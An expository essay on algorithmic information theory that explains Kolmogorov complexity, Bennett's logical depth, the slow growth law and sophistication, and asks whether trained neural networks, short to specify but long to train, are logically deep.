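# Logical depth and trained neural networks: short to specify, long to compute

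## Programs, descriptions and how a neural network is trained

Logical depth measures how long it takes to compute an object from a description that is close to the shortest possible. The physicist Charles Bennett proposed it in the 1970s. An object is deep, in his sense, if a short text can specify it but only a long computation can produce it. A trained neural network, the kind of system behind today's chatbots and image recognisers, seems to be an example, though it is not certain that it fits the definition. The code that trains it is short and the data already exist, but the network doesn't exist until the processors have completed the whole training run. If trained networks are deep, the history of the training run may belong in any good explanation of what the network does.

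Bennett's idea comes from algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

### Programs as descriptions

Claude Shannon's standard theory of information works with probabilities, so measuring the information in *War and Peace* would require a probability for every novel that Tolstoy might have written. In *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (1965, in English 1968), the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov doubted that such a distribution meant anything. He proposed instead to measure the information in a single object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin reached the same idea independently around the same time. According to Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, Solomonoff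 wanted a theory of induction and Chaitin wanted a definition of randomness.

The definition is short. Fix a programming language and write the object as a string of bits, x. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here U is the machine that runs the programs and |p| is the length of program p. (The literature has two versions, depending on whether a program must mark its own end. For a string of n bits they differ by at most something of the order of log n, which is negligible here.)

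Two strings, each a million bits long, illustrate what K measures. A million zeros have a tiny K, because the short program "print 0 a million times" produces them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a K close to a million, because no program that produces them is noticeably shorter than one that quotes the whole string.

The remaining string comes from a cellular automaton, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update together by a fixed local rule. In Rule 30, a cell's next value depends on its current value b and the current values of its left neighbour, a, and right neighbour, c. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) gives the next value as a ⊕ b ⊕ c ⊕ bc, where ⊕ is addition without the carry, so that 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. From a single 1 in a row of zeros, the pattern spreads by at most one cell in each direction per step, so after 500,000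 steps it occupies a stretch of 1,000,001 cells. Much of that stretch looks irregular, but its K is tiny too, because the rule, the starting row and the number 500,000 fit in a few lines of code.

Conditional complexity, written K(x|y), measures how short a program for x can be if it receives a second string, y, as input. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, gives the example of sending x to a friend who already has a similar string y, which can make the message much shorter. Having y never makes the shortest program more than a constant longer than it would be without y, since the program can ignore y. For a trained network, the natural choice of y is the training data, and much will depend on whether the data count toward the length of the network's description.

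The choice of programming language changes K by no more than a constant. Shen compares the argument to a self-extracting archive, which includes the decompression software in case the recipient lacks it. Similarly, putting a Python interpreter written in Lisp in front of any Python program turns it into a Lisp program. The interpreter's length doesn't depend on the string, so the shortest Lisp program for x is longer than the shortest Python one by at most that length. The same argument works with the languages swapped. Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, and a few hundred bits are negligible for a long novel. For short strings the constant is large compared with K itself, and he called it meaningless to ask how much information 0110 carries about 1100.

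Most strings, like the coin tosses, cannot be compressed much. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs shorter than n − c bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than 1 in 2ᶜ of the strings can be shortened by more than c bits. For c = 10, that is fewer than one in a thousand. Shen asks his readers why they should not buy a compressor advertised as shrinking every long file to 90% of its size. No such compressor can exist, because there are too few short files for each long file to have its own.

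### Why nobody can compute K

No program can compute K(x) for every string x. Running every program in order of length until one outputs x doesn't work, because some programs run forever and no general test identifies them in advance. Bédard's proof rules out every other method too. Suppose a program M could compute K. Then another program could go through all strings in order, use M to compute K for each one, and output the first whose K exceeds a million. If M and the surrounding instructions take 10,000 bits, the number one million adds only about 41 more in Bédard's encoding. A program of roughly 10,000 bits would then output a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can output, which is a contradiction, so M cannot exist.

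It is still possible to bound K from above. Any program that produces x shows that K(x) is at most the length of that program, and searching for shorter programs can keep lowering the bound. The search eventually reaches the true value, but there is no general way to tell when it has. Lower bounds are far harder to get. Chaitin showed that any given system of axioms that proves only truths can prove "K(x) is greater than n" only for n below some fixed limit. Shen puts the limit at 100,000 or less for most natural choices. A string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K above 100,000, yet ordinary arithmetic or set theory cannot prove it of that string. Similarly, an engineer can give a short description of a file of network weights, but has no general way to show that it is close to the shortest.

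### Short descriptions that take long to unfold

K does not measure running time. The short program for a million zeros finishes about as fast as a machine can write them. If the short program for the Rule 30 row computes the rows one after another, it has to update about 250 billion cells to output a million bits.

Natal and Al-saadi (2024), in *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition*, found a small shortcut that works for every one-dimensional cellular automaton. They compose the rule with itself, so that each application of the new rule advances the row by several steps. This cuts the time for n steps from the order of n² to the order of n²/log n. At half a million steps log n is about 19, so the computation is still enormous. A much better shortcut for Rule 30 in particular might still exist. Stephen Wolfram, in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), offered a prize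 for settling a version of this question, namely whether finding the nth cell in the column directly below the starting 1 takes at least on the order of n operations. Over the first billion steps that column has 500,025,038 black cells (1s) and 499,974,962 white ones, much as coin tosses would. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) leaves the prize question open but shows that any finite-state machine that reads the binary digits of n, lowest first, and outputs the nth cell needs at least 8,191 internal states. The Rule 30 row therefore certainly has a short description, but we know only that it is slow to compute with the methods found so far.

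Kolmogorov raised the general issue at the end of a 1965 paper, where he remarked that short programs can produce some objects with a very small K only after computations of "thoroughly unreal duration". He promised to return to the subject but never published the study. Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023), in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*, reconstruct the argument he probably had in mind. For any computable time limit for strings of n bits, however generous (say 2ⁿ steps), some n-bit strings are not output within the limit by any program shorter than n bits, because there are too few such programs. The alphabetically first of these strings can be specified by this definition and the value of n, which takes about log n bits. For n equal to a million, that means some 20 bits plus a fixed set of instructions. Yet every program for the string that is shorter than a million bits runs past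 the limit. The slowness here is proven and does not depend on anyone's failure to find a faster method.

Such strings are artificial. Semenov and colleagues also retell a more natural example, which the computer scientist Leonard Adleman gave in 1979: the largest prime factor of 2¹³⁶ + 1. This phrase identifies the number completely, but finding its digits means factoring 2¹³⁶ + 1, which was hard at the time. Ordinary laptop software now factors numbers of that size, 41 digits, in seconds. Computers became faster, but people also found better factoring algorithms, which are themselves fairly short programs. So an object can look slow to compute only because nobody has yet written the right program.

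### How training works

A neural network is a long arithmetical formula with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Its input is also a set of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or a code for each word. The network multiplies these by weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function and repeats this over many layers. Training is the search for weights that make the output useful. It needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the output is.

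The smallest possible case has one weight, w, and predicts w times its input. Suppose the input is 2, the right answer is 6 and w starts at 1. The prediction is 2, and with squared error as the loss, the loss is 16. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as w increases, which here is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. Because the gradient is negative, increasing w slightly would reduce the loss. A gradient step multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from w. With a learning rate of 0.05, w goes from 1 to 1.8 and the loss falls to 5.76. The next step takes w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps bring w closer to 3. Dividing 6 by 2 gives this answer directly, but nobody knows a formula that gives the final weights of a large network with many nonlinear layers, so engineers train it with gradient steps.

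In practice, each step averages the gradients from a group of training examples, called a batch. A language model's examples are stretches of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its loss is high when it gives a low probability to the token that comes next. Training involves chance in the starting weights and the order of the examples. Software usually generates both with a pseudorandom number generator, a short deterministic program that expands one number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. A few lines of code and a seed can therefore describe a billion starting weights, even though the weights may look incompressible, much as a few lines describe the Rule 30 row. During training, engineers periodically save copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

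The computation used in training is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOPs, or 6N per token. Processing a token uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N. Working out the gradient means going back through the layers, which takes about twice as many operations, 4N, because the software must calculate how the loss depends on each weight and also on each intermediate result. The rule is approximate because it suits networks that use all their weights on every token, and it leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another in long texts.

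Training a small language model with 10 million parameters on 200 million tokens of text takes 6 × 10⁷ × 2 × 10⁸ = 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. A processor that sustains 10¹³ FLOPs per second needs 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes. With batches of 100,000 tokens, the run has 2,000 gradient steps. If both the model and the text were a thousand times larger, training would take a million times as many FLOPs, and the same processor would need 38 years. Companies shorten the time by spreading each batch over thousands of processors, but they cannot run all the steps at once, because every step starts from the weights that the previous step produced.

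### A hundred lines of code and millions of weights

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) starts from the observation that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. A hundred lines of 50 characters each come to about 40,000 bits, while ten million weights at 32 bits each come to 320 million. Researchers understand the code and teach it to students, but Lillicrap and Kording think nobody could explain in comparable terms how the trained network tells a cat from a dog.

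Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difference to compressibility. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet a player can avoid ever losing by following three rules. No such short list is known for Go, although people have long written books in search of one. They also report that attempts to compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, had trouble getting below about 100,000 parameters. That result reflects the compression methods available in 2019, which give an upper bound on K but cannot show that no shorter description exists.

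The figure of 100 lines, taken alone, makes a trained network seem shorter to specify than it is. The program is short partly because it calls software libraries that contain far more code. The theory can treat a library as part of the programming language, since it is the same for every network that uses it, but its length is a constant that is large compared with 40,000 bits. The data matter more. Lillicrap and Kording themselves say that most of the information in a working network comes from the world. They give the example that people know balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns hold them, and no short rule generates such facts. In the notation above, the hundred lines, with the settings and the seed, bound K(weights | data). They do not put the same limit on K(weights), because a program that isn't given the data must also contain the photographs, or some other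 source of what the network learned from them.

The running time is also unsettled. A slow training run shows only that one program for the weights is slow. A program that quotes the weights is fast but as long as the weights themselves, and there may be programs between these two that nobody has written. It remains open whether a trained network's description is still short once it includes everything the run needs, and whether another program of about the same length could produce the same weights quickly.

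## Logical depth: what Bennett defined and proved

Bennett came to logical depth from a question in physics. A sealed aquarium under a lamp, filled with the chemicals that existed before life, would eventually contain fish and green plants if it were large enough and had enough time. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett asks what quantity would have increased by then.

Free energy, the capacity to do work, is a poor measure of organization. A vat of nitroglycerine has more of it than a human body, and a flask of sterile nutrient has more than the bacterial culture it would soon become if a single bacterium were added. Entropy and K are nearly equal for typical states, and both are highest for disorder such as a row of coin tosses. Even in a genome, much of K comes from what Bennett calls frozen accidents, evolutionary choices that could just as well have gone another way. He also considered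 mutual information, the number of bits saved by describing two parts of an object together. But smashing glass with a hammer instantly creates a lot of mutual information, because two spoonfuls of the powder share the shapes of their matching fracture surfaces.

The abstract of Bennett's 1988 paper, which Bédard reprints, instead suggests that the human body and the digits of π contain "internal evidence of a nontrivial causal history", while a gas, a perfect crystal and a row of zeros do not. The evidence has to be in the object's present state, but the object doesn't have to be active. It is hard to believe that a fossil, for example, could exist without a long evolution behind it.

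To make this exact, Bennett treats the programs that output x as rival explanations of x. In a later essay, *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, he describes a program that can be compressed by s bits as containing s bits of ad hoc assumptions, because it spells out things that a shorter program could derive. If we accept Occam's razor, the shortest program is the most plausible explanation of x, and its running time is the number of steps in the most plausible history of x. The theorems about depth hold without this assumption, but we need it to treat depth as evidence about the past.

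### Two definitions and a tolerance

Bennett first tried to define depth as the running time of the shortest program, as Semenov and colleagues recount, but this definition is too unstable. Suppose the shortest program for some string has 5,000 bits and takes 10¹⁵ steps, while another has 5,001 bits and takes a million steps. The depth would be 10¹⁵. In a slightly different programming language, the second program might be two bits shorter, and the depth would fall by a factor of a billion for the same string. The largest prime factor of 2¹³⁶ + 1 is a real example, because the faster factoring programs are somewhat longer than one that tries every divisor in turn.

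The remedy is to let slightly longer programs count too. In the simpler version of the definition, which *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) gives, the depth of x with a tolerance of c bits is the least running time among programs at most c bits longer than the shortest:

depth_c(x) = min { T(p) : U(p) = x and |p| ≤ K(x) + c }

Here T(p) is the number of steps that program p takes. With a tolerance of ten bits, the example string has a depth of at most a million steps in both languages.

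Bennett settled on another version. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) quotes his reason, which is that it seemed to give a stronger slow growth law. An object x is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that computes x in fewer than d steps is compressible by at least s bits. As a formula, the depth is

D_s(x) = min { T(p) : U(p) = x and |p| < K(p) + s }

Bennett's version compares the length of p with the shortest description of p, while the simpler version compares it with the shortest description of x. The two can disagree about whether x is deep when a fast method for finding x needs random choices. Suppose a quick algorithm finds x using a million coin tosses, and almost any tosses will do. A program that contains the algorithm and one particular set of tosses is fast. It is about a million bits longer than it needs to be to specify x, so it doesn't count under the simpler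 version. But it is also incompressible, so it does count under Bennett's version, which makes x shallow. Bennett thought there might be objects that can be computed quickly using many different sets of random tosses but not by any short, fast program, though nobody had proved it. Any program close to K(x) in length is nearly incompressible, so an object that is deep in Bennett's version is also deep in the simpler one, apart from a constant in the tolerance.

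The word "significance" comes from statistics. Suppose a computer is given random bits as its program, and consider only the runs that output x and stop. In this form of the definition, x is t-deep with b bits of confidence if fewer than 1 in 2ᵇ of those runs took t steps or less. With b = 20, the chance that x was produced that quickly is less than about one in a million, roughly the chance of twenty tails in a row. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013), in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, proved that Bennett's compressibility version implies this one with the same number of steps and almost the same number of bits. The reverse implication loses more precision. Getting from a high probability of fast production to a single short, fast program would take a time-limited version of a theorem by Leonid Levin, and in 2013 they called this a major open problem.

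The million zeros and the million coin tosses are both shallow under every version of the definition, because each has a fast program of nearly minimal length. Bennett's candidate for a deep string was the second million digits of π, which look random but come from a short program that has to compute π first. He noted that the string had not been proven deep. It is not a strong example today, because ordinary software computes two million digits of π in seconds.

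The tolerance must be neither too large nor too small. Once it reaches the difference between the length of x and K(x), the program that quotes x qualifies and every string is shallow. The lower limit comes from the overhead of simulating one simple universal computer on another. Bennett put this at a few thousand bits, and depth is reasonably robust only for strings longer than that. Running times also vary more between machines than program lengths do. One machine may need t² + 4t + 23 steps for what another does in t, so depth is independent of the machine only up to a polynomial. A parallel machine may also give much lower depths than a sequential one.

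In the discussion after his talk, someone asked Bennett about an operating system that prints the human genome whenever a user presses H. He answered that such a system should count as part of the program, since a computer that contains a genome is not a simple computer. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) deals with a related difficulty by measuring descriptions on one fixed machine and counting work on whatever system does the computing. This lets us compare how much work a system needs to reach the same goal from different starting states.

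An object can be old without being logically deep. Old rocks contain isotopes that show how long ago they solidified, but Bennett does not count them as deep if a computer can simulate their ageing quickly. Any fast computation from a concise description makes an object shallow, even if no physical process could follow the same shortcut. He contrasts this with thermodynamic depth, another proposed measure, which depends on the object's actual history and would be large for an igneous rock.

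### The slow growth law

Bennett wanted a measure of organisation for which a sudden large increase is practically impossible. For example, a sterile flask does not suddenly fill with bacteria, although the second law of thermodynamics would permit it because the free energy would fall. He proved that logical depth is such a measure in a theorem called the slow growth law. A fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability.

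The proof of the deterministic part is short. Suppose that y is d-deep with s bits of significance, and that a program q turns x into y in t steps. Take any program p that computes x in fewer than d − t steps. Joining p and q with a few fixed instructions that pass p's output to q gives a program of length |p| + |q| plus a constant. It computes y in fewer than d steps (ignoring the time for the handover). Since y is deep, the joined program must be compressible by at least s bits. Decompressing it and removing q recovers p, so p has a description of about |p| + |q| − s bits and is compressible by about s − |q| bits. This holds for every program that computes x in fewer than d − t steps, so x was already deep, with a significance of about s − |q| bits.

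For example, suppose y is 10¹⁵-deep with 5,000 bits of significance, q is 1,000 bits long and runs for 10⁹ steps, and the fixed instructions take up 500 bits in total. Then x has a depth of at least 10¹⁵ − 10⁹ steps, with at least 3,500 bits of significance, so q has added at most 10⁹ steps of depth.

Depth can still grow if q runs for a long time, because t is then large and the theorem permits a large difference in depth between x and y. The length of q also matters. A program that ignores x and prints y is fast, but it is as long as y, so s − |q| leaves no significance and the theorem implies nothing about x.

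For a random process, the coin tosses count as part of the program. Suppose in the same example that x is shallow because it has a fast program that is compressible by only 100 bits. For the output to be as deep as y, the joined program with its tosses would have to be compressible by 5,000 bits. The program for x, the map and the fixed instructions can account for at most 1,600 of these, so the tosses would have to be compressible by about 3,400 bits. The chance of that is about 1 in 2³⁴⁰⁰, by the counting argument that shows most strings are incompressible.

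The law also gives an upper bound on depth. If a computer can simulate a physical process from a simple start in t steps, the process is unlikely to produce anything much deeper than t. All of this is a theorem for strings, but extending it to physical systems such as flasks and aquariums requires the further assumption that computers can simulate physical processes efficiently. Bennett calls the physical law "putative".

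### Relative depth, and objects that are cryptic, ambitious or wise

An object y is deep relative to x if all near-minimal programs that compute y from x are slow. The definition is the same as before except that the program receives x as input, and x does not count toward the program's length.

Two shallow objects can be deep relative to each other. Suppose x is a deep string, r is a string of coin tosses of the same length, and y = r ⊕ x is their sum, bit by bit without carrying. In a toy example, if x is 1010 and r is 0110, then y is 1100. Since y is as random as r, both are almost certainly shallow. But r ⊕ y gives x back at once, so the pair is deep, and the only short programs that compute y from r go through the long computation of x. This doesn't break the slow growth law, because whoever made the pair needed x, and the depth was in the relation between r and y from the start.

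Bennett's later essay also defines three other kinds of object. One is the cryptic object, for which it is hard to find a near-minimal program even with the object in hand. A good pseudorandom generator should produce such objects. For example, it might expand a seed of 10,000 bits into a million bits in a fraction of a second. The output is shallow, because the generator and the seed make a short, fast program. But recovering that program from the output requires finding the seed, which no short program can do quickly if the generator is secure. A deep object, by contrast, takes long to compute even from its shortest description. Whether cryptic objects of this kind exist depends on whether secure generators do.

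An object is ambitious if, when run as a program, it computes for a long time before halting. The shortest program for a deep string is ambitious but itself shallow. It is incompressible to within a constant, so the shortest way to produce it is essentially to print it verbatim, which is fast. The program contains all the information in the deep string but no evidence that anyone has ever run it.

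An object is wise if it is deep and many other interesting deep objects are shallow relative to it. The standard example is the halting sequence, whose nth bit is 1 if the nth program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. Juedes, Lathrop and Lutz point out in *Computational Depth and Reducibility* that this sequence contains little information. Its first million bits can be computed from the number of the first million programs that stop, which takes about 20 bits to write down. A computer can run all million programs side by side until that many have stopped, and the rest are the ones that run forever. This may take longer than any computable function would predict.

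Anyone who had the halting sequence could answer any yes-or-no question that a computer can settle, by writing a program that stops exactly when the answer is yes and looking up its entry. A million coin tosses contain a million bits of information, but they help to solve quickly only the problems that randomised algorithms solve quickly anyway. Juedes and colleagues proved that this contrast is general, at least for infinite sequences. If a sequence can be used to compute more than a negligible share of the computable sequences within some computable time limit, it must be deep. Chaitin's number Omega, the probability that a randomly typed program stops, encodes the answers of the halting sequence in exponentially fewer bits. Omega is shallow and random, and extracting the answers takes so long that it is no use in practice.

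### How evidence of a history survives and disappears

Copying a deep object hardly changes its depth. A short, fast program turns x into two copies of x, and another turns two copies back into one, so by the slow growth law neither x nor the pair can be much deeper than the other. The same argument applies to padding x with zeros or random digits. Likewise, the first bacterium in the flask brings in nearly all of the depth, and the billions that follow add little. According to Bennett, a single DNA molecule is enough to show that a long evolution took place. He also said that a beer-can pull-tab he had picked up outside a hotel probably made the ground around it nearly as deep as the civilisation that brewed the beer.

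Mild noise lowers a string's significance but barely changes its depth. The million-bit string from Kolmogorov's argument has a very short description, but no program under a million bits can output it within the time limit. If 1% of its bits are flipped at random, a list of the flipped positions takes about 81,000 bits, so the slow program and the list together describe the damaged string in roughly that length. A fast program for the damaged string cannot be much shorter than 919,000 bits, because adding the list to it would give a fast program for the original. The gap between the fast and slow descriptions, which was close to a million bits, is therefore still more than 830,000. Flipping half of the bits at random, however, produces a random string, which is shallow.

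If a pseudorandom generator had supplied every accident in the history of the Earth, the resulting living things would have a very small K, because the laws, the starting state and the seed would specify them. Bennett argues that their depth would still be about the same as that of real living things.

A system that runs for long enough becomes shallow again. Bennett's example is a reversible cellular automaton that starts from a simple pattern and at first gets steadily deeper, since its state reflects how long it has been running. With N bits of memory, it can pass through about 2ᴺ states before it has to repeat one. At an arbitrary moment in that run, writing down the number of steps takes about N bits, so the description "run the rule for this many steps" is no shorter than quoting the state. Although the state still came from a long computation, the fast program that quotes it is now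 as good an explanation as the true history.

Something similar happens at thermal equilibrium. A few numbers such as temperature and pressure fix the system's statistics, and its state is a random sample from them, whatever state it started in. Dead bacteria stay deep for a while, but they are shallow once they have decayed to carbon dioxide and water. A system can also be far from equilibrium and still keep little evidence of its history. The Sun's ratio of hydrogen to helium shows its age, but turbulence probably destroys all trace of where its sunspots used to be. The solid Earth keeps far more evidence. A long history therefore produces a deep state only if the system has some means of keeping records.

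### What is provable about depth

In principle, we can prove that a string is deep. Suppose we have a k-bit program for x, and we run every program of up to k + c bits for d steps. If none of them outputs x, the depth of x with tolerance c is more than d, because K(x) is at most k. But there are too many programs to run in practice, about 10³⁰¹ even if k + c is only 1,000.

Proving that a string x is shallow is generally impossible. One must show that a fast program for x is close to minimal, which requires a lower bound on K, and Chaitin's theorem rules out proving such bounds beyond a fixed limit. The only exceptions are strings like the row of zeros, whose fast program is so short that no other program could be much shorter. A string that looks random could always be the output of a small, very slow program that nobody has found. Bennett compares this to the state of science, where phenomena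 that people don't yet understand look more random and less deep than they are.

Deep strings exist, and Bennett specifies one with an argument like Kolmogorov's. His algorithm simulates all computations of fewer than 2ᴺ steps and prints the first N-bit string whose total probability under those computations is below 2⁻ᴺᐟ². This string is 2ᴺ-deep with about N/2 − log N bits of significance, minus a constant for the length of the algorithm. For N = 10,000, that is nearly 5,000 bits, minus the constant. But the algorithm needs memory exponential in N and time doubly exponential in N, so no physical process could carry it out.

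Proving that real processes produce deep objects depends on open problems. A machine with N bits of memory can compute for up to 2ᴺ steps, so it might be able to produce something exponentially deep. Proving that it does requires ruling out every faster way to compute the same output. P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input size, and PSPACE is the class solvable with polynomial memory, however long it takes. If P = PSPACE, a polynomial-time algorithm could always predict what the small machine will do, and nothing it produced would be more than polynomially deep. Most theorists believe that the classes differ. Bennett derived exponential depth from a stronger assumption, the existence of pseudorandom generators that pass every polynomial-time test.

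A proof that P ≠ NP would also separate P from PSPACE, since NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, lies between them. No one had found a proof by early December 2026, when Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that there were no good approaches and he did not expect to see one in his lifetime. A week earlier, Aaronson (2026) had come to feel that a proof was not far off, as he wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. He had just seen AI-written proofs of lower bounds on the computation needed to multiply matrices, a kind of result he had never expected to be much easier than P ≠ NP.

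AI has also found shortcuts where theorists had assumed there were none. The exponential-time hypothesis was that any algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true, needs time exponential in the number of variables. Researchers had derived many other hardness results from it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI proved the hypothesis false in October 2026. The new algorithm is still far slower than polynomial, so it doesn't settle P versus NP. But the result is a reason to treat a claim of depth as conditional if it rests on a hardness assumption or on nobody having found a faster method.

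The choice of tolerance is a further difficulty, which better lower bounds will not remove. Antunes and colleagues proved that, at every sufficiently large length, there are strings for which one more bit of tolerance lowers the depth from a value that grows faster than any computable function to a computable one. This is partly because some n-bit strings have uncomputably large depth with no tolerance, while a tolerance of about n bits reduces the depth of any n-bit string to at most roughly n log n steps, the time it takes to print the string from a program that contains it. The drop happens over about n one-bit increases, so at least one of them must account for an uncomputably large part of it.

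So the tolerance Bennett introduced to make depth stable doesn't make it stable at every level for every string. A single figure for an object's depth can depend on an arbitrary choice of tolerance, so it is more informative to give the range of tolerances over which the object stays deep. For Bennett's constructed string, that range is close to half the string's length, and over most of it, changing the tolerance by a few bits makes no difference.

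## Sophistication and other measures of structure

Logical depth counts steps but doesn't measure how much structure they produced. For a trained network, the amount of structure may be more interesting, since it should correspond to how much the network has learned. K doesn't measure structure either, because it is highest for the results of coin tosses, which have none. Since the 1970s, mathematicians have therefore tried to split an object's shortest description into a part for its structure and a part for its random details, so that they can measure the structure alone.

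### A model, and the data given the model

Kolmogorov proposed such a split in talks in 1973 and 1974. Semenov and colleagues explain it with a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads two times out of three, and we write 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A million tosses give roughly 667,000 ones. To describe the string, we can state the number of ones, which takes about 20 bits, and then give the string's position in the alphabetical list of all million-bit strings with that many ones. The list has about 2⁹¹⁸³⁰⁰ entries, so the position takes about 918,300 bits. With high probability, no description is much shorter.

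The set of strings on the list is a model of the tosses, and the position specifies the data given the model. The set of all million-bit strings is slightly easier to describe, but the position takes a full million bits. Because this model doesn't capture the coin's bias, the total is about 81,700 bits too long. With a set that contains only our string, the position takes no bits and the total is close to K, but the model takes 918,300 bits and every accidental toss counts as structure. Kolmogorov's idea was to choose the model with the shortest description among those whose total is close to K. For the biased coin, that is the set of strings with the right number of ones.

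For a million flips of a fair coin, the right model is the set of all million-bit strings. It takes about 20 bits to specify, and the other million bits are randomness. Semenov and colleagues quote a survey in which the best model of the *Mona Lisa* would describe the painting up to the brush strokes.

### The definition of sophistication

Koppel gave the name sophistication to the length of the model part in the late 1980s. He wanted to know the least amount of planning that must have gone into generating a string. Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow later simplified his definition to roughly this:

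soph_c(x) = min { |p| : p halts on every input, U(p, d) = x for some d, and |p| + |d| ≤ K(x) + c }

The model here is a program p, which outputs x when given the data d, and c is a tolerance like the one for depth. A finite set can be written as such a program, which reads a position in the set and outputs the string there. For the fair coin, p can copy its input, and for the biased coin it needs the length and the number of ones. In both cases the sophistication is a few dozen bits plus some fixed instructions. *Meaningful Information* describes sophistication as the algorithmic version of a minimal sufficient statistic, which in statistics is the smallest summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to the model. For coin tosses, that summary is the number of heads.

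The program p must halt on every input. Otherwise, p could be an interpreter for the programming language and d could be the shortest program for x. This pair is nearly as short as possible for any string, so every string would have the same sophistication, the length of the interpreter. The halting condition excludes the interpreter, which runs forever when given a program that runs forever.

Sophistication is at most K plus a constant, because a program with x built in can always serve as the model. The million zeros therefore have low sophistication. The million coin tosses also have low sophistication, because they have almost no regularity to describe. Strings with high sophistication exist, but sampling from a distribution with a short description is unlikely to produce one. *Algorithmic statistics* shows that such a distribution is itself a good model of a string drawn from it. The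 chance that the string has more than c bits of regularity that the distribution misses is at most 1 in 2ᶜ.

### Effective complexity and computational depth

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd arrived at a similar measure in the 1990s, which they called effective complexity. Their models are probability distributions. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, made the definition precise. The total information of a distribution E is

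Σ(E) = K(E) + H(E)

where H(E) is Shannon's entropy, roughly the average number of bits needed to single out one outcome. A string x is typical for E if its probability is not much below 2 to the power −H(E). The effective complexity of x is then the smallest K(E) among the distributions for which x is typical and Σ(E) is close to K(x).

Ay and colleagues motivate this with a scientist who has a single observation and wants a theory that explains it. The theory should be simple, which means a small K(E), but it should also not allow too many other outcomes, which means a small H(E). The scientist may also require the theory to explain certain facts rather than treat them as accidents, such as why the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, is about 1/137. This excludes some simple theories and can raise the effective complexity, so the measure partly depends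 on which facts she considers important. Without such requirements, effective complexity hardly differs from sophistication. Bédard (2020), in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, credits Paul Vitányi with proving that finite sets, probability distributions and programs that always halt give nearly the same results when used as models.

Computational depth splits K differently. Let Kᵗ(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. The computational depth of x is

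Dᵗ(x) = Kᵗ(x) − K(x)

Computational depth is the number of bits we could save by allowing more than t steps. Logical depth uses the same trade-off between time and length, but there we fix the number of extra bits and look for the shortest time. The million-bit string from Kolmogorov's argument has a computational depth of nearly a million bits, as long as t is within the time limit used to construct it. The million zeros and the million coin tosses have almost none.

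Suppose a trained network's recipe is far shorter than its file of weights, and no short program produces the weights much faster than training does. If t is shorter than the training run, the computational depth is at least roughly the difference between the two lengths. If t is longer than the run and the recipe is nearly the shortest program that produces the weights, the computational depth is about zero. So computational depth can detect a training run only if we choose t based on how long that run took.

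### Running time on the Busy Beaver scale

Sophistication is a length in bits and logical depth is a time, so comparing them requires a conversion. The usual one is the Busy Beaver function B(n), the longest running time of any halting program of at most n bits. B(n) grows faster than any computable function. A fixed routine added to the program that runs for B(n) steps can count those steps and then run for 2^B(n) more. The routine adds only a constant length to the program, so B(n + constant) is at least 2^B(n). The same argument works with any computable function in place of the power of 2.

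The inverse function B⁻¹(T) gives the length of the shortest program that runs for at least T steps and then halts. A program can run for 10²⁵ steps by counting to 10²⁵ in a loop, and the exponent 25 takes only five bits to write. A tower of a thousand tens, each the exponent of the one below, is a vastly larger number of steps, but the loop needs only about ten bits to specify the tower's height. B⁻¹(T) is large only when T exceeds the running time of every short program that halts.

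Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, proved that logical depth and sophistication nearly coincide on this scale. If x has n bits and depthᴮ is B⁻¹ of the logical depth, then there is a constant e such that, for all sufficiently long strings and every tolerance c,

depthᴮ(x) with tolerance c + e log n ≤ soph_c(x) + e log n

soph(x) with tolerance c + e log n ≤ depthᴮ(x) with tolerance c, plus e log n

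Each measure, given a slightly larger tolerance, is at most the other plus a term of order log n.

The first inequality holds because the model p halts on every input. A program that contains p and the length of d can therefore run p on every input of that length and find the longest running time. So a program only slightly longer than p can run for longer than p takes to produce x.

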